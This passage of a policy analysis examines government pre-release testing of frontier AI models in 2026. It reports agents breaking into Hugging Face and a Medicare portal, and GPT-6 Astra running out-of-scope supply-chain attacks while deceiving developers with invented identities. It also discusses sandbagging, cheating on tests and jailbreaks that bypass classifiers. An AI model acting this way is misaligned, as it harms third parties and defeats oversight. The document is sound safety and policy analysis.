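The last factor counts only harm that would otherwise have happened. If the lab would have found and fixed four out of five such dangers on its own, the government's contribution in the top row falls from $300 million to $60 million. The second factor is also easy to overestimate. A model that can recognise a test and behave well during it may be especially dangerous, and a test's record on ordinary models is weak evidence of how well it would work on such a model. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the review.

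### Time for defenders to prepare

Extra time is most clearly useful against cyberattacks, because defenders can use it to repair the flaws that attackers would exploit. If defenders need D days to repair a flaw and they get T days' notice before attackers can find it, the system is exposed for D − T days, or not at all if T is larger than D.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the company's scheme for giving defenders early access to a model, reports that serious flaws found by the model took two weeks to patch on average. By convention, the finder then keeps the details secret for about 45 more days so that users can install the patch. D is therefore about 59 days for a flaw that somebody finds and reports immediately. Users are exposed for 56 days with three days' notice and for 29 days with 30 days' notice. With 90 days' notice, the patch is in place before attackers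 can exploit the flaw.

Notice counts only from the day it reaches someone who can repair the software. If officials spend their access period under Executive Order 14409 writing a classified assessment, that time doesn't count toward the trusted partners' notice. In the ten-month project described earlier, the partners would get the model about 30 days before the public, leaving 29 days of exposure. But if officials found the flaws at the start of month 8 and told the software's maintainers at once, T would be about 60 days and there would be no exposure. This assumes that officials disclose the flaws instead of keeping them for espionage.

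The end of the notice period is also uncertain. Attackers may gain little from the public version of the model if the developer's safeguards hold, but they may gain the ability well before the planned release if a rival releases a similar model without safeguards or thieves copy the weights.

Early access looks much less useful against biological dangers. There is no equivalent of a quick software patch, and vaccines and stockpiles take far longer to prepare than any review period under discussion. A month's notice of a model that gives expert help with a pathogen is useful mainly for strengthening the model's safeguards or persuading the developer to delay release.

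### Claude Mythos Preview

The best real case for testing the lead-time argument began on 7 April 2026. In its original announcement of *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. It gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, many of which had already been using the model for several weeks, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

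The 150 or so organisations that joined in June were based in more than 15 countries, and some were in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. If that forecast is right, T starts in April 2026 and ends between December 2026 and June 2027. It would then last roughly 8 to 14 months, several times the 59 days an average flaw needs.

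But maintainers don't always have time to fix the flaws reported to them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse, and which volunteers often look after). The maintainers had patched 75, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. If all 75 patches came in the 45 days since the launch, the remaining 455 reported flaws would take nine more months to patch at that pace, until February 2027. This estimate is probably too pessimistic because, as Anthropic pointed out, the programme was early in the usual 90-day disclosure window, and Anthropic may have missed some patches released without a public notice. It also conceded that its reports were adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

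Companies that fix their own code did far better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers using a weaker, publicly available Anthropic model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The same notice therefore helps a browser maker with a security team much more than it helps a volunteer who already has a backlog.

It is less clear how much governments added. Anthropic chose the staged release itself. It had been discussing the model with American officials, and it lists the government among those it worked with before the June expansion, but it doesn't describe anything officials did that the partners couldn't have done without them. The case is good evidence that time helps defenders, but weaker evidence that a government has to see the model for them to get that time. Officials would matter more with a developer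 that planned only a brief partner stage, like the few days OpenAI suggested for Astra, if they could persuade it to extend the stage or start warning maintainers beforehand.

### Classified knowledge that labs lack

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a blueprint for a federal framework, argues that the government has capabilities "that no private company can replicate". It lists classified intelligence, expertise in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence, and secure computing facilities.

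A government's classified knowledge would raise the chance that a test reveals a model's dangers. Suppose a model explains how to stabilise a chemical. A lab's experts might judge that the answer adds little to textbooks. An official who knows that a foreign weapons programme has failed at exactly that step for years would judge it differently, but could not tell the lab why. An intelligence agency may also know which kinds of industrial equipment an adversary has studied, and therefore which attacks to test first.

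OpenAI asserts this advantage without giving a case in which classified knowledge changed the verdict on a model. Such a case might well be secret, so the lack of public examples isn't strong evidence against the argument, but outsiders must take it on trust. OpenAI also implies in the same blueprint that the knowledge doesn't reach the testers automatically, since it asks Congress to direct national security agencies to supply CAISI with staff and data, and to secure access to classified computers for it.

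### An outside check on a lab's claims

A lab has reasons to tell customers that its model is powerful and to tell regulators that it is safe. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws Anthropic reported had been patched and that something about the data seemed "fishy". His larger complaint was that the company withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Anthropic withheld them on the grounds that publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers.

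A government tester could get around this problem by examining the flaws in secret and then telling the public whether the totals are right. This check could matter a good deal. Of the first 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious and that people then assessed, 1,587 were real and only 1,094 were confirmed as serious. Relying on the model's ratings would have overstated the number of serious flaws among them by 60 per cent.

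However, most of the people who discovered this were from six private security firms working with Anthropic, so an outside check does not have to come from a government. A public body, though, doesn't depend on the lab for its next contract and can compare models from several labs. But if it never publishes its conclusions, as the early CAISI agreements allowed, only officials benefit from the check.

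Kolt and colleagues also expected scrutiny to give less cautious labs a reason to invest in safety. But they recognised that a lab legally required to hand over its safety test results may decide to run fewer rigorous tests.

### A last chance before an open-weight release

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so testers need to find any dangers before then. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, so a useful test measures what it can do without its safeguards.

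Seeing such a model early can prevent more harm, which raises the fourth factor in the product, but it doesn't help with the third. An official who can only advise may be unable to stop the release. Maintainers would still benefit from the warning, but they would have to finish their work by the release date.

The other difficulty is coverage, since American officials see models from developers that have agreed to show them, while an open-weight model from any country is available everywhere. The response to the Hugging Face break-in illustrates this problem and a drawback of keeping strong models closed. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the attack because the safeguards on proprietary models had blocked its requests. A review that kept such models off the internet would also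 have taken a tool away from the victim.

### Informed policy instead of surprise

Kolt and colleagues complained that technology had often caught regulators off guard. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address general-purpose models. Officials might have written those drafts differently if they had known what labs were training.

OpenAI makes a similar argument about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Its blueprint calls this potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade and points out that policymakers have no reliable way to measure it. Without measurements, they can't decide in advance what level of progress should lead to new safeguards. OpenAI has its own interest here, since it asks Congress in the same document to override state laws on the same risks, but the measurements would be just as useful.

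A legislature that takes two years to pass a law could learn nearly as much from a good report published a month after the model came out as from a review before release. Seeing a model early helps more with decisions a government can make quickly, such as moving staff, changing how it protects its own networks, or issuing an executive order. The benefit also builds up over several models, because it takes a series of results to show how fast capabilities are growing.

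### Is the eve of release too late?

Access shortly before release can be early enough to address misuse by outsiders, provided that T is at least as long as D, because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach. But a model that acts on its own can do damage as soon as its developer gives it tools and internet access. In the ten-month example, this could happen in month 6, two months before the American access period opens. Thieves could also take the weights at any time after the main training run.

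Apollo Research, an AI safety group, made the fullest version of this argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The most advanced systems will exist inside the companies that build them before they exist anywhere else. AI researchers are the scarcest workers in those companies, so using a model to do part of their job is worth more to its developer than almost any other use. The leading company could build its next model faster, pull further ahead and have even more reason not to share the model that helped it. A government that looked only at released models would miss the most advanced ones.

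Apollo worried that a company might unknowingly use a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend, to do AI research or even safety research. The model could gather resources and influence while its overseers thought it was helping. Apollo also worried that rapid internal progress could go unnoticed and give a company so much power that it disrupts democratic institutions. To reduce these risks, Apollo wanted labs to tell selected government agencies about a system's capabilities, test results and safety measures before using it internally. Governments might offer energy and better security in return.

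This was a forecast from April 2025, and Apollo acknowledged that little was publicly known about how labs use models internally. Labs also earn their money by releasing models, which gives them a reason not to hoard their best systems. The Mythos Preview case fits the forecast only partly, because Anthropic kept its most capable model from the public but gave misuse as the reason and shared the model with about 200 organisations. Kwon and Casper argue that, whether or not labs hoard their best systems, a company's internal use of its models determines what it can release later, so officials would find the earliest signs of the next product there.

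OpenAI accepts part of the argument. In its blueprint, it warns that evaluations triggered by a release may not show governments how capabilities evolve, and it proposes periodic assessments that would also cover powerful internal systems.

An earlier examination is less likely to find a danger, because a smaller share of the versions a lab tries internally will turn out to be dangerous and an unfinished model is harder to test. A small institute that examined every internal version would also have less time for the models that millions of people were about to use. It makes more sense to examine a model when something changes what it can affect, such as the first time it runs for long periods with internet access, than at every checkpoint.

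### When governments heard about the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of their hacking ability. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI (2026) said the most capable of the models was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. Even a strict review before public release would not have applied to that model.

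Hugging Face, the victim, raised the alarm. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion. By then the company had told law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own investigation only on 20 July, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). It told the public the next day. An unnamed source told Business Standard that OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, but the White House did not say when.

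American authorities therefore knew about a break-in within a week of its start, but they probably could not have known whose models were behind it until about 20 July, a week after it ended. A reporting duty could not have helped them find out sooner, because OpenAI didn't know either, but better monitoring inside the company might have.

Notification was slower in the Australian case. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that there was no notification until 10 September, which was 84 days after the access.

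The blog Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Guardian*, dates OpenAI's discovery to mid-August, during a review of earlier training and testing that followed the Hugging Face incident. Neither the company nor the agency running the portal noticed for about eight weeks, and OpenAI then knew for nearly four more weeks before Australia did. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account, but it has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

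On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it had notified dozens of third parties about unwanted activity by its models during training and testing. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* cites press reports that the affected organisations included the Securities and Exchange Commission and the departments of Education and Commerce. Commerce was on that list even though CAISI, which is part of the department, had an agreement to test OpenAI's models. Officials can't learn what other copies of a model did during training by testing their own copy. They need the developer's logs or people inside the company.

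### Can officials use what they learn?

Sceptics doubt that officials would know what to do with a warning, and the Australian case partly supports them. OpenAI sent its notice to a public mailbox at Services Australia, which runs Medicare's payments, and staff read it on 11 September. Services Australia reported the incident to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email arrived, according to Bot Mutiny. Albanese called the use of a public mailbox unacceptable and wanted the investigation to find out why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

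Kolt and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They wanted any government body that receives such reports to be able to keep them secret, understand them, respond with adequate resources and legal authority, and act impartially. They called this combination a new "muscle" that governments would need time and talent to build. Australia already had a competent agency in the Signals Directorate, but the message went somewhere else first. Governments can easily fix that kind of failure by naming a contact who answers at any hour.

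A shortage of expertise takes longer to fix. OpenAI's blueprint would build up CAISI's staff, funding and computing power before making evaluations compulsory, which implies that CAISI isn't ready to test every frontier model on a deadline. One reply is that officials will learn by evaluating models, and that Kolt and colleagues would have independent scientists advise them in the meantime. This is reasonable for slow policy questions, but less reassuring when a release is three weeks away and the finding is ambiguous.

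However, a government can respond in some ways without understanding the model. The open-source maintainers in Project Glasswing had more warnings than they could handle and too few people to write patches. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations when it launched the programme. A government with a month's notice could pay for many more programmers, even if none of its officials could read the code.

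## What have government testers found in unreleased models?

Government testers have found security flaws, strong hacking abilities and a tendency to exceed instructions in unreleased models. Nobody outside government can say how often they miss such things, because most of their results are secret. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but its agreements with developers also cover tests after release. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that only some of the evaluations involved unreleased models, and CAISI's announcement didn't say how many. The public evidence comes from a much smaller set of tests, most of them British.

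### The joint tests of 2024

UK AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing advanced models before release. That April, the British and American institutes (the American one later became CAISI) agreed to test models together and share access to them. They then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. UK AISI published the Claude results on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model went on sale, and the o1 results on 18 December, about two weeks after o1 went on sale.

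### Flaws that companies fixed

The clearest evidence that government testing changed a product comes from the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for a user on its own computer. Early access helped CAISI's team learn how the system worked, but the team attacked the product only after its release. It found two new flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

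CAISI first thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. After more analysis, the team combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. Testers with only a few days might have stopped at their first conclusion. OpenAI credits quick exchanges with the testers for the repairs and also mentions joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse.

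Anthropic gave a similar account that month. It had let both institutes attack several versions of the filters that guard its Claude models, and it restructured those filters because of one weakness they found.

Companies rarely publicize flaws in their own products, so these accounts deserve some trust. But both companies wanted to show that voluntary cooperation works, and neither published a full list of the testers' findings and what happened to each.

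### Hacking tests on Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI measures models' hacking ability in two main ways. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In a cyber range, it has to chain many such steps across a simulated network.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from April 2026. The model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level cyber challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Another test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

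Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the network's ordinary computing part, so the failure reveals little about how well it can attack the equipment.

UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the true success rates are wide, at 26 to 88 per cent for The Last Ones and 7 to 65 per cent for Cooling Tower. The improvement on The Last Ones could therefore be luck, although the first completions of Cooling Tower make a real gain more likely. If the gain is real, a government that tested only the April version would have been underestimating the model within weeks.

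UK AISI calls the April test "pre-deployment", although Anthropic's partners already had the model when the company announced it, and the newer checkpoint arrived during the limited release. The institute doesn't claim to have influenced Anthropic's decision to keep the model from the public.

Test scores alone do not seem to determine whether a model is released. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on UK AISI's expert tasks, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had scored 73 per cent in April, so a gap of a few points means little. Yet OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, while Anthropic held Mythos Preview back. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics cited the similar scores when they accused Anthropic of exaggerating. The scores can't settle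 that argument, because they measure what a model can do, not how well a company's filters would stop a criminal from using it.

### GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, with the filters that block cyberattacks switched off. The testers gave the model a security task inside a simulated internet and looked for supply-chain attacks, which were outside the task's scope. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts software that the victims will later install.

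GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks. Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't work out how uncertain the percentages are.

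The opening summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In UK AISI's test, however, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets nearly five times as often as its predecessor. Both results could be right, since an ordinary coding task gives a model less reason to attack strangers' software than a hacking exercise does. But someone who read only the summary would not have expected UK AISI's finding, which the institute published on 28 September, 25 days after the release.

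This is the best public example of a government test adding to a developer's own account. It is a weaker example of a test averting danger, because OpenAI released Astra with safeguards designed to block this behaviour, and neither account shows that the finding changed those safeguards.

UK AISI also had a recent reason to look for supply-chain attacks, because one of its tests had gone wrong in July. It was comparing an old range with a new one in 122 runs with seven models. In 19 cases, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to the technical paper that Willison quotes. The most serious case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was already on the market. The model created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models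 hacking during testing* (2026) also names GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and UK AISI knows of no harm.

The mishap shows that government testing has its own risks. It also gave the institute a pattern to search for in Astra. UK AISI considers past incidents a valuable guide for such tests, but concedes that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown is still an unsolved problem.

### Tests after release

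UK AISI's hardest cybersecurity test is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. In December the institute announced that two models had broken it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

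The median cost of a successful run was $168 with the newer Astra and $429 with the older one, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The test was easier than UK AISI intended, because a router fault let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first. The institute had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, and no security team was watching the network.

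GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for almost three months by then. Help Net Security doesn't say whether UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The advice is useful, but defenders could have used it months earlier to prepare for GPT-6 Astra.

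The two institutes were quicker with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out after the model's launch on 16 July but before 27 July, Moonshot's deadline for letting anyone download the weights. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. They finished this preliminary assessment within the eleven days, but they would have had no power over the release if they had found the model more capable.

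### When testers did not get the model

In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley Park summit, Politico reported that most leading labs had not given UK AISI access to their models before release.

The next public dispute concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the safety commitments it had signed at a summit in Seoul the year before. They complained that it had published its safety information late and had not made clear whether governments had tested the model. Google said it had kept its commitments and that UK AISI had tested the model, but it told *Time* magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release. The Seoul commitments asked companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which is vague enough to support either side.

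On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving UK AISI access, although similar American bodies had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that UK AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had the model at launch.

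Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let it see new models before UK AISI did. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico, and a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, which carried Bloomberg's story, describes UK AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. By 11 October the administration had reversed its request, according to a *Telegraph* report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

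These gaps skew the record because a lab that expects an embarrassing result can decline a voluntary test, and the public would probably never learn what the testers would have found.

### Why a short test can miss a danger

UK AISI's week of testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 was unusually well documented. Its accounts of the Mythos Preview tests give the number of attempts and the computing budget, but not how many days the tests took.

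Extra days may matter more for what testers can do between runs than for the number of runs. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours to break Zero Energy. Twelve such runs in a row would take three weeks, but testers can start all twelve at once and have most of the results within a few days. If the results expose a fault in the test, such as the one in the router, testers have to fix it and start again. They also have to read what the model did, and they need to have built the range before the model arrives.

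Testers can miss a rare ability if they run a model only a few times. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all of its first ten attempts about 35 per cent of the time, but a real attacker could keep trying.

Weak elicitation, the failure to draw out what a model can do, is probably a more serious problem. Results depend on the tools testers give the model and on how many tokens (small pieces of text) they let it process. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. On its shorter tasks, the institute allows only 2.5 million so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. Even so, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so those tasks couldn't show how much more it could do.

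Testers with reduced access can also miss a model's abilities. Switching off a developer's external filters, as in the Astra test, does not remove any refusals the developer trained into the model.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. UK AISI names this as the main limitation of its Astra result. The model might have attacked more freely because it suspected the targets were fake, or held back because it suspected someone was watching. Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an open-source agent in a sealed test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator despite initial countermeasures.

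A model could fail a test on purpose to look harmless, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags of its own accord, but a government tester can't rule out sandbagging from a low score alone. Cheating can have the opposite effect, because a model that exploits a fault in a test can score higher than its skill warrants. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

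A high score on a well-built test is more informative than a low one. Finishing The Last Ones proved that Mythos Preview could do it, but the model's failure on Cooling Tower in April did not establish a lasting limit, because the next checkpoint succeeded.

### From finding a danger to preventing harm

| Test | Before or after release | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Before | None known |
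| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Early access, but the testers found the flaws after release | OpenAI repaired them |
| Claude's filters, 2025 | At several stages of development | Anthropic restructured the filters |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Before any public release | None reported |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May 2026 | During the limited release | None reported |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | After launch, before the deadline for releasing the weights | None reported |
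| GPT-6 Astra, supply-chain test, September 2026 | Before | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, December 2026 | After | New advice to British organisations |

The table supports the claim that government testers can detect dangers. They found flaws that developers had missed, measured abilities that were growing within weeks, and caught behaviour that a developer had played down in its summary. But the only changes developers reported in these cases were repairs to safeguards and products. None reported delaying or cancelling a release because of a government test.

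Repairing a flaw does not prove that harm was prevented. We could count the two ChatGPT Agent flaws as averted attacks only if we knew that criminals would have found them before OpenAI did. They might have, since the product was already public, but CAISI's own specialists nearly dismissed the flaws.

Officials may have secretly stopped something serious, but outsiders have little chance of checking. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House had declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the voluntary testing framework, despite agreeing to a settlement of sorts in September after the group sued. The unpublished tests could include failures as well as successes, so their secrecy is no reason to assume that they went better than the published ones.

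There is also no comparison group. Labs that volunteer for testing may already be more careful than those that don't, so a better safety record among them might have nothing to do with government testing. Small numbers are another problem. Suppose 40 models went through government testing, 40 similar ones did not, and each untested model had a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious incident. If testing halved that risk, we would expect two incidents among the untested models and one among the tested models. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, or reverse it.

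## What happened when the US government suspended Fable 5 three days after release?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model released to the public three days earlier. Anthropic switched it off for everyone and did not restore it until 1 July. American officials had helped test the model's safeguards before launch, but the order came after researchers at Amazon found a weakness.

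### What officials had seen before launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was the public version. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous hacking requests and stop the model from answering. Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless. Because of this safety margin, a user who got past the classifiers would not necessarily obtain anything dangerous.

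Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The total doesn't show how many of those hours American officials contributed or what they concluded.

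A person close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of the planned release and that the government had not objected (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Another told Reuters that Anthropic had received the government's approval, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). No law required approval, so "approval" may mean only that the government did not object.

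President Trump ordered the voluntary framework on 2 June. Anthropic launched the models a week later, before the framework and its rules on access periods and trusted partners existed.

### Amazon's report and the 90-minute demand

Press accounts trace the order to Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, after his researchers had got Fable 5 to give them restricted information about cyberattacks. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

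Anthropic has since confirmed that Amazon researchers wrote the report behind the order. The role of Jassy's call is less certain. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the model's risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called. It is also unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, while Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security.

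Another possible trigger came on 10 June, when a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated Fable's safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). But the Amazon report is the one Anthropic and the government spent the following weeks reviewing.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

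Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, calls the letter the most significant American intervention in an AI company's operations to date. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so Americans lost access too, although the letter did not mention them.

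### How serious was the weakness?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the government's side the next day. He said a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos 5, and that this made a cyber weapon operable. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that, according to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" when Amodei refused.

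Anthropic called the technique narrow. It essentially consisted of asking the model to read some software and fix any flaws. In its first statement, the company mentioned only a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June it added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which makes the finding look somewhat more serious. But Anthropic had by then repeated the exercise with other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and all eight it tried could write the same demonstration. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, an earlier version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, so if those results are right, Lutnick's letter denied foreigners something they could get from a Chinese company.

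Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she wasn't wholly independent, but her view was common among security specialists. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June supporting the company.

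Anthropic has published much better evidence than the government about what Amazon's technique achieved. It named the models it tested and reported what they produced, while the government published no technical assessment. But officials may have been worried about what the next jailbreak would achieve. Anthropic itself expected that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official who thought the underlying model was dangerous could take even a minor bypass as a sign that the safeguards would not hold.

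In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) separates two principles a government could apply. One is to restrict a model only if it gives adversaries something they can't already get, which was in effect Anthropic's argument. The other is to restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. The first principle does less damage to American companies, but it requires officials to know what every rival model can do, and the ability may have spread by the time they have proof. The second is easier to apply but would cover nearly every frontier model. Lutnick didn't make clear in his letter which principle he was using.

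The government may also have had an undisclosed reason for the suspension. Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company. Outsiders have seen no evidence for the suspicion, but if it was correct, it would help explain the government's haste.

### How an export-control letter to one company works

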